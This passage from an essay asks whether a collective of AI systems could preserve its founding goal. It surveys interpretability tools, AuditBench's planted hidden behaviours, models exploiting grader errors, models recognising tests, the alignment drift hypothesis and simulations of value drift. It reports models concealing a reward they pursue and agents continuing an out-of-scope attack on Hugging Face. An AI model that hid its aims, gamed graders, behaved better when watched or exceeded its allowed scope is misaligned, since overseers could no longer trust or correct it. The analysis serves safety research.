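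Written reasoning is the text that many models produce before they answer. It is the easiest of the three to read and the closest to a confession, and it can leave things out in the same way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Its activations, which the researchers translated into text, showed that it had registered which numbers would score. (The result was fragile, and small changes to the prompt altered it.)

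This gap may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers have become more worried that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

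### Access without understanding

In Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau points out that neuroscientists can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons, while he can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. The hard part is making sense of them. Bau reduces this to asking what information the network has and what it uses that information for.

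The second question matters more for a collective. A member might have a detailed and accurate representation of the founders' goal and use it only to predict what its supervisors want to hear. Finding that representation would then be no evidence that the member pursued the goal.

Researchers first hoped to match each neuron to one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how they turned to combinations of neurons instead, with some early success in 2023. By 2024 and 2025 the results looked much less clear. Different teams found different combinations in the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

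Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has since argued that the original hope was closer to the truth. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative signals separately, have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls this an important result but does not think it means that interpretability will soon be solved. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes the possible benefits of solving it, including a near-perfect "brain scan" that runs constantly while a model works, but says the field is very far from that. Even if researchers knew the main function of most neurons, they would still have to learn how those neurons combine to produce a decision.

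Two leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems with more direct practical value (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey reports that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already builds some of its working monitors on tools that do this. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

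A collective decades from now might have far better tools, but the assumption that AI systems will be able to read one another's minds depends on an advance that has not yet happened.

### Turning activity into text

The translation tool that exposed the even-number reward is a natural language autoencoder. It involves three copies of the model:

1. Researchers run the first copy, which they leave unchanged, and record an activation, h.
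2. The second copy turns h into a short piece of text.
3. The third copy sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Its attempt is ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the second and third copies so that ĥ gets closer to h.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The tools in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

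A text can score well without being true or even readable. The two trained copies might have developed a private code that only looked like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the texts described something the model used. As Opus 4.6 began the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the tool's text mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then wrote a line about a mouse or a house. This is much better evidence than a plausible description alone, though the success rate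 is modest.

The tool's output also includes fabricated details. Given a passage on Korean history, it correctly identified the dynasty but named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Researchers can check such claims against the passage, but they have nothing equivalent for checking a claim about what the model intends.

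Researchers can test readings of a model's internals by changing the situation and checking whether the readings change as expected. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected a test. As expected, these were more common in a standard coding benchmark, where they appeared on 26% of problems, than in real conversations, where they appeared in less than 1%. The researchers warn against treating such percentages as the model's actual level of suspicion. The pattern is a problem for any collective that tests its members with simulated temptations, since a member that recognises a test might behave better than usual.

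The computation required also limits how much a collective could inspect. The tool generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so a full reading of an instance that had processed 100,000 tokens would take about 50 million tokens. A collective could do this for its most important decisions, but probably not for every routine conversation.

### Finding a hidden aim

Researchers test inspection by planting an aim in a model and asking someone else to find it. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of deferring to users who are wrong. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

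With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue and did not inspect the target's internals. The five tools that read or altered internal activity helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more robustly against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these five tools than with conversation alone.

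One reason is that the investigator often failed to use what it found. In a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, one tool revealed activity related to programming competitions, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they did not have. The investigator wasted time on those, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

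These figures probably understate what inspection can do now, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But they may also overstate it because, as with model diffing, a planted behaviour is probably easier to find than an aim that developed gradually.

In a harder test, Anthropic's auditors had to find the one motivation behind dozens of odd habits in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The motivation was to exploit known errors in the systems that graded the model. Auditors with the text tool found it between 12% and 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data, while those without the tool found it less than 3% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three out of four human teams uncovered a planted aim of this kind.

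A 12% success rate can still be useful if audits are repeated. If audits succeeded or failed independently, 20 of them would have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer. The collective would then have to pick it out from as many as 19 wrong ones, but checking a specific suspicion is usually easier than thinking of it. Repetition would help much less if the audits failed for a shared reason.

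A collective may not always need to know what a member's new aim is. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which proposes training models to report their own hidden objectives, distinguishes detecting that a model has a bad objective from identifying what it is. Detecting a bad objective would be enough to justify resetting the member. To prevent a recurrence, the collective would also need to know what the objective is, because that might point to the input or training that caused the change.

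Showing that a model is not deceptive is harder than showing that it is. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand before they could rule out deception, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. One response in the discussion of the post is to run only the part they understand. That would be a good solution if the omitted part did nothing useful, but researchers could be sure of that only by understanding it.

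### When drift is rare

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose 10 of a collective's 10,000 members have drifted. Its test catches 90% of drifted members and wrongly flags 1% of faithful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Faithful | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

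Only 9 of the 109 alarms are real, about 8%. A second test with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged members, would leave about nine alarms, eight of them real. But this works only if the two tests give false alarms for different reasons. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicion of being tested in 50 ordinary coding sessions, they got two false alarms, both in conversations about how to design tests. Repeating the same check would probably have flagged the same two sessions.

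False alarms do much less harm in a collective than in a church. An inquisitor who was wrong 100 times out of 109 would have ruined 100 innocent people. A collective could reset all 109 flagged members, and the 100 faithful ones would lose whatever they had learned since their last snapshot. It could therefore use a far more sensitive test than any human court should.

*AGI and lock in* suggests using transparency tools to look for thought patterns that show doubt about the institution's original principles. A member that is seriously considering whether Ann's duplicate is a person will probably show such patterns, even though the collective needs its interpreters to consider that question. Newman wrote that ten thousand difficulties do not make one doubt. A collective that reset every member with a difficulty would end up with members that had never thought about hard cases.

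The one drifted member that the test missed may be a bigger problem than the 100 false alarms. Suppose ten members drift every month and the collective resets every member it flags. If the test misses one of the ten by chance, it will probably catch that member the next month, and an average of about one drifted member will remain after each check. But if one of the ten each month has a kind of drift that the test can't detect, these members accumulate, and after ten years there are 120 of them.

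### The alignment drift hypothesis

In 2025 Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal turned this worry into the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed and unreliable checks. Developers correct the drift they detect, though the system may then drift again, and they leave in place any drift the checks miss.

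They compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. Warmth is a special state, and random motion tends to destroy it. A burner can keep the pot warm only until the gas runs out. They suggest that any fixed set of checks may likewise run out.

They also raise a good objection to their own argument. A system whose misalignment escapes every check is in a special state too, so random changes should not favour it over alignment. The hypothesis needs another reason to expect drift toward hidden misalignment, such as that there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. As far as they knew, nobody had tested that claim when they wrote.

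One simulation tested how fast drift might happen in a population of 10,000 agents. All began aligned, but they differed in how likely they were to drift and how easy their drift was to detect. At each step some agents drifted, and selection removed those whose drift was detected. Alignment fell slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

The reason is that agents that drift quickly get weeded out early, so the remaining ones are increasingly stable. In the simulation, the expected time before an agent drifted grew in a straight line with the number of steps. If that time is cn at step n, then about 1/(cn) of the aligned agents drift at that step, and the total loss by step N is roughly

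(1/c) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ (ln N)/c.

With c = 50, for example, the population would lose about 4.6% of its agents to drift between steps 10 and 100, and about the same number again between steps 100 and 1,000. This pattern is far better than a constant rate of loss for an institution meant to last a million years.

However, the result depends on the starting population. If it includes many agents that hardly ever drift, selection isolates them quickly. When Clymer and colleagues started with fewer such agents, more misalignment built up and became undetectable before the rate levelled off.

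Their second simulation models training rather than selection. It has only four adjustable numbers, including how aligned a model is and how much a detector overstates that alignment. Each time the detector reported a problem, training improved the alignment a little but also made the detector a little less reliable. They compare this to hammering a nail into a box that slides further away with every blow. When they added a penalty for making the detector worse, alignment no longer fell to zero. Real models might face a similar penalty if the detector relied on internal structures that the model needs to do its work. A collective could also reserve some of its checks for measurement and never train against them.

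Clymer and colleagues then trained real models to see whether they would drift, with inconclusive results. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed little drift. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. They also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers did not train it to be harmless or honest, reasons in a mostly benign way. Overall, they guess that the hypothesis will prove either false or harmless, although they think it could describe more powerful systems better than current ones.

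They are optimistic partly because of a comparison with religion. They imagine an authoritarian country whose citizens begin by loving the government and turn against it about once a decade. The regime spends a tenth of national income on finding rebels, scans everyone's brain at the front door and stages fake uprisings to see who joins in. They say many religions and ideologies have survived with much weaker safeguards, so alignment might too.

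This is fair as far as survival goes, but the religions we can point to are the ones that lasted, and many of them lasted by changing. Christianity survived the Reformation, though each side thought the other had abandoned it. If "survive" means that people still use the name and honour the founders, the comparison is encouraging but shows little about whether a goal would stay the same. Weak safeguards may also have helped religions last by leaving room for disagreement, which the brain scans would remove. Flexible amendment rules seem to help constitutions last in the same way.

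### Inspecting the inspector

The text tool's two trained parts begin as copies of the model they inspect. One advantage is that they already have the model's concepts. In the chocolate experiment, the tool could draw on things the target had learned that were absent from the tool's own extra training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that because the tool learns to describe an activation as fully as possible, it may report honestly on a model that would have lied about itself.

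But an inspector made from the same weights may share the fault it is looking for. Someone would then have to inspect the inspector, and another copy may have the same fault. Adding copies therefore doesn't help much, just as voting doesn't help much when the copies make the same mistake. Some information may also be in a form that a model cannot put into words, and a copy could easily have the same difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether their tool would detect such information.

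A collective could keep an inspector from its founding and use it on later members. This may work for members that have had only some further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tools transferred well between such versions, though they did not study this carefully. It would not work for a successor with a new design, because the old inspector could not interpret its activations.

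The collective could also build inspectors of a different kind. A simple statistical probe, which looks for one pattern in the activations, has less scope to invent things than a language model, but it finds only what it was trained to detect. Human inspectors would not share the weights at all, and they would be an obvious safeguard for a collective whose goal people had chosen. But they would be slow, and they would need tools to read the activations.

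Perhaps the best way to limit the regress is to test inspectors on known faults. As in *AuditBench*, the collective could train drift into some members, mix them with the rest, and count how many an inspector found. This would measure the inspector's skill without requiring the collective to trust it, though only for the kinds of drift that someone had thought to plant.

Direct inspection is least likely to reveal a misunderstanding that the inspector shares. Suppose the AI instances guarding a city's water have all come to regard it as safe whenever nobody complains. None of them is hiding anything. An inspector with the same weights examines one instance's internal activity as it reads an empty complaints file, and translates that activity as "confirming that the water is safe". The translation is correct by the inspector's own understanding of safe water.

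## Advantages that human institutions would have over an AI collective

If every priest in a church misread its creed in the same way, a layman could still object, because the creed is written down where anyone can read it. An AI collective might have no such text to check its doctrine against.

### A goal that nobody has put into words

Churches and states usually write their doctrine down early on, but an AI model gets its goal from training, and that goal may be one that neither the model nor its developers have ever stated. For example, the instances that guard a city's water might have learned to keep the water safe, to keep residents from complaining, or to please whoever scored them. All three goals could lead to the same behaviour in every training case, and copying the weights perfectly for a million years would not show the collective which one it was preserving.

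People can also point to the faults in a written doctrine by quoting it, which they can't do with a tendency in an AI's weights. The US Constitution of 1787 counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress, and it required free states to hand back those who escaped. Abolitionists could quote both clauses, and the amendments of 1865 and 1868 overrode them.

This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Christian bishops did not agree on a common creed until 325, almost three centuries after Jesus died, and every doctrine leaves much unsaid. AI developers write founding documents too, such as the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. But Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment* that it may be hard to check whether a model really applies such a document to every important decision.

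The best reply is that a capable AI system would work out its own goal and write it down. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. A goal-preserving collective would have reason to do this because it is hard to preserve a goal it can't describe.

However, if the goal is a muddle of tendencies, clarifying it means choosing among them. A comment under *Value drift threat models* suggests that in a messy network perhaps only the most central goal stays stable when the system reflects on itself, and even that is not guaranteed. The water-guarding instances might write down "keep the water safe" and leave out a weaker tendency to tell residents the truth about it, and error correction would then preserve the omission.

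### A faulty start, faithfully kept

Writing the goal first and giving it to the systems doesn't solve the problem either, because they may not adopt it. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested this with 1,238 simulated people based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each simulated person received a short biography, a communication style and a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

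The agents then talked in pairs, for about six conversations each, about topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After every conversation, a summary was added to each agent's memory, including any sign that its values were changing. An AI judge rated the values each agent expressed in its first two conversations and over its whole history.

| Model | Expressed its assigned values at the start | Drifted afterwards |
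|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Most agents therefore started with the wrong values and kept them. Even if every agent that drifted had started with the wrong values, more than 90% of the agents that started that way would have kept them. These figures use a strict measure. On a more lenient one, between 37% and 53% of agents started out faithful and fewer than 3% drifted.

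The errors also tended to go in the same direction. Based on the survey data, 10.3% of the agents started out both traditional and survival-minded, but by the end the judge put between 18.4% and 39.2% of them in that group, depending on the model. A vote among the agents would not have corrected the error, because so many shared it.

Giving agents biographies as well as values seemed to make them less likely to start out faithful to those values. When Atif and colleagues gave 82 agents only their values, the share that started out faithful rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Some of this gain may come from the choice of agents, since the smaller group probably contained fewer of the moderate profiles that were hardest for models to express. Agents told to argue persuasively were also much more likely to depart from their values.

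The low drift figures are weaker evidence than the high failure rates. One rating covered the first two conversations and the other covered the whole history, about a third of which was those same two conversations, so the ratings were bound to be similar. The prompt also told agents that values are "deeply ingrained" and change only slowly. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, and six conversations provide little evidence about a collective meant to last for centuries.

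The agents were also playing assigned characters, so an agent that failed to adopt its character may have expressed the model's own values instead. Those values are in the weights, which never changed during the experiment, and that alone could explain much of the stability. If so, a collective that relied on a written charter might preserve the values its members had before they read it, rather than the charter's.

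Founders could respond by testing their systems before putting them in charge. In this study, two conversations were enough to reveal that more than half the agents had the wrong values, and founders who saw a result like that would start again. The errors most likely to become permanent are the ones the tests miss, and a collective that resists all change would protect those along with everything else.

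### More thought in every year

People measure the age of a doctrine in calendar years, but an AI system could do far more thinking in a year than a person can. At 100 times human speed, it would do 10,000 years of thinking in a century. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimates that a typical brain emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed. It would live through roughly a century every month and then need to retire. About a thousand such careers would fit in a calendar century, so minds that never died could still have something like generations.

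Suppose an interpreter has a 0.01% chance of drifting in each year of thought. At human speed, its chance of drifting within a century is about 1%. At 100 times human speed, it would do 10,000 years of thinking in that century, and the chance would be about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). To be as stable as a person per calendar year, the faster system would have to be about 100 times as stable per year of thought.

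This calculation assumes that thinking causes the drift. Some causes occur on a fixed schedule, such as a law that human voters pass every four years, and a fast mind doesn't encounter those more often. But according to *AGI and lock in*, faster thinking would also speed up technological progress and struggles for power, so outside events could happen closer together too.

Hanson argues in *On value drift* that concern about the future should follow actual rates of change, not an arbitrary outside clock. On this view, a collective that kept its goal through 10,000 years of thought would have done something no church has managed, even if only a century had passed. That is a fair way to judge the achievement, but people who set up a collective to protect their grandchildren would still care about calendar time, because their grandchildren will live in it.

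A collective could also limit how much any one system thinks. If its interpreter decided 1,000 hard cases a year and needed an hour of thought for each, it would run for only ten hours a year at 100 times human speed. The collective could restart it from the same snapshot for every case and leave it switched off otherwise, so it would never accumulate more than an hour of experience. Speed would then be an advantage, because rulings would come quickly.

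The same limit would be much harder to impose on engineers, who need long experience to be useful. Less experienced systems could supervise them, but the delay might let a collective's rivals get ahead.

### Rivals that reward a bent goal

An AI system would normally resist changes to its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a robot built to play chess resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The paper allows for exceptions, since a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and one that had lost a war might give up part of its goal to save the rest. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) adds that a system might change its own goal to become better at bargaining and cooperating.

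Competition can also change a population's goals without any system deciding to change. If systems with altered goals gain more resources and use them to make more copies of themselves, most systems will eventually have altered goals.

Chassang tested this with 100 simulated farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Luna made the decisions for each farm according to a constitution, which was a short list of principles and also the farm's only memory. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and each round had five steps:

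1. Each farm chooses a seed to plant. Some seeds yield more than others.
2. The program pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each sees what the other's constitution requires and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they brew beer.
3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion.
4. Each farm revises its constitution in the light of what has just happened. A quarter of the farms, chosen at random, also have one place in the list rewritten from scratch.
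5. Forty farms close. Farms that invested more are more likely to win the new ones, which inherit their constitutions.

Chassang compared four constitutions in ten runs each, and all the farms in a run began with the same one. Every constitution required farms to give humans at least half their beer. Altruists had no rule about trading partners. Enforcers refused partners who did not promise at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refused partners who were not equally selective. Pragmatic norm enforcers gave less when their partner made no promise to share, and relaxed their trading rules when farms in general were giving little.

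| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Sharing declined in every group, and in the last 20 rounds it averaged about 6% across the first three groups. The farms usually weakened the commitment to humans, added conditions to it or replaced it with notes about which seeds grew best, rather than dropping it all at once. Many farms also kept refusing partners, a habit meant to protect sharing, after most of the sharing had stopped.

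Chassang's mathematical model helps to explain the collapse. Suppose norm enforcers give away a fraction s of their beer and trade only with one another, while selfish farms give away nothing and can trade only among themselves. If selfish farms make up a fraction u of the population, an enforcer's growth is proportional to (1 − s)(1 − u) and a selfish farm's to u. The two are equal when

u = (1 − s)/(2 − s).

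If enforcers give away half their beer, the threshold is one third. Selfish farms die out below it and take over above it. Pragmatic enforcers do better because they stop giving when they are losing, much as flexible constitutions tend to outlast rigid ones. The founders might reasonably ask whether a farm that gives only when it isn't losing still has the goal they gave it.

However, the rewriting in step 4 may have caused more of the decline than competition did. Each round, it affected a quarter of farms and one of ten places in the list, so it had about a 2.5% chance of erasing a given farm's sharing rule. After 90 rounds, about 10% of family lines would still have the original rule, even if every farm had expanded equally. If those farms gave half their beer and the others gave none, the average would be 5%, close to the 6% that Chassang found.

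This estimate is rough because some farms may have reinvented the rule and others may have lost it in the general revision. Selection clearly mattered too. By the same calculation, rewriting alone would give an average of about 18% over the whole run, but altruists fell below that and all three groups with trading rules exceeded it. Chassang also chose high rates of rewriting and replacement so that the simulation needed less computation, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence of how fast a real collective would change.

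A collective without rivals could give up expansion without another group overtaking it, but its goal could still change if members kept rewriting their principles. It would also have to choose which members to copy. Copying those that finished the most work would reward members that cut corners on the goal. It could instead copy the most faithful members, if it could recognise them.

Bad principles can also spread without whole systems being copied. Chassang discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and coordinated through a message board they had set up. One agent passed on a mistaken idea of how its task was scored, and later agents accepted it. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued partly because its peers were doing it.

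Chassang adds that agents can discipline one another only while production is spread among many of them. A farm that could brew beer alone would not be harmed if others refused to trade with it. A collective that removed its rivals by concentrating production could therefore lose this way of disciplining its members.

Writers disagree about how much competition would change goals in the long run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, about "locust-like" value systems that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* questions whether even severe competition among AI systems would destroy all other values. A patient system might grow as fast as a locust-like one and pursue its real goal later, although outsiders would find it hard to tell the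 two apart in the meantime. Dominance on Earth might not last forever either, since Hanson expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

Human institutions also compete, and Chassang compares the farms to companies whose public-spirited principles give way to profit. But human institutions grow slowly, which is mostly what protects them. A church that relaxes its rules may need decades to win many converts, which gives stricter churches time to respond. An AI system that gains a thousand computers can fill them with copies of itself the same day.

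### Recovering a discarded reading

People in the same institution rarely all agree, and those who lose an argument often keep their view and teach it to others. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten, the sun disc, and tried to erase other gods' names. After his death the traditional religion gradually returned, so enough Egyptians must have remembered it and wanted it back.

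Some institutions deliberately preserve losing arguments. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around 200 CE, records minority opinions and explains that a later court may wish to rely on one. Four US Supreme Court justices dissented from the wiretapping ruling of 1928, and their arguments were still in the law reports when the Court adopted their conclusion in 1967.

An AI collective could do this more thoroughly with archived snapshots, which could argue for their views and respond to objections. Snapshots can also preserve a reading after it has lost its last believer, which human variety cannot do. Marcion, a second-century Christian teacher, rejected the Old Testament and founded a large movement, but his own writings survive only in his opponents' quotations.

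But a stored snapshot of a model can do nothing until an operator runs it, whereas Akhenaten's subjects did not need his permission to remember their gods. If the collective has come to regard an old interpretation as a dangerous error, it has a reason to delete any snapshot that holds it or leave it switched off. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says human values typically change when one faction wins a fight and then tells everyone why the outcome was good. In an AI collective, the winners would also control the stored snapshots.

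A rule could require the collective to restart every archived model once a decade and publish each model's answers to a list of open questions. That would help, though members could still ignore the answers. Protecting the rule without creating a new danger would also be difficult. MacAskill proposes regulation to preserve a variety of values in human society, and Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central power able to limit competition might fix everyone's values itself.

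Human dissenters keep developing their interpretation of a doctrine, while an archive preserves an interpretation only as it was when it was stored. The Karaites, for example, inherited a view of the Sabbath from their ancestors but kept arguing about whether lamps could burn on that day, and changed their minds. A stored snapshot of an AI from before minds could be duplicated would have no view on duplicates until someone briefed it.

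The collective could instead maintain a dissenting minority by training some members on rival readings and letting them argue for those readings without giving them power to decide. Assigning different views in a prompt would probably not be enough. In Atif and colleagues' study, 19.8% of agents were assigned to be moderate on both scales, but the judge placed only between 6.6% and 13% there by the end. Different training might produce more lasting variety, but the collective would then include members whose goals it did not fully share.

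Snapshots are most useful for recovering an interpretation that an earlier version of the collective held, and they can't supply one that was missing from the beginning.
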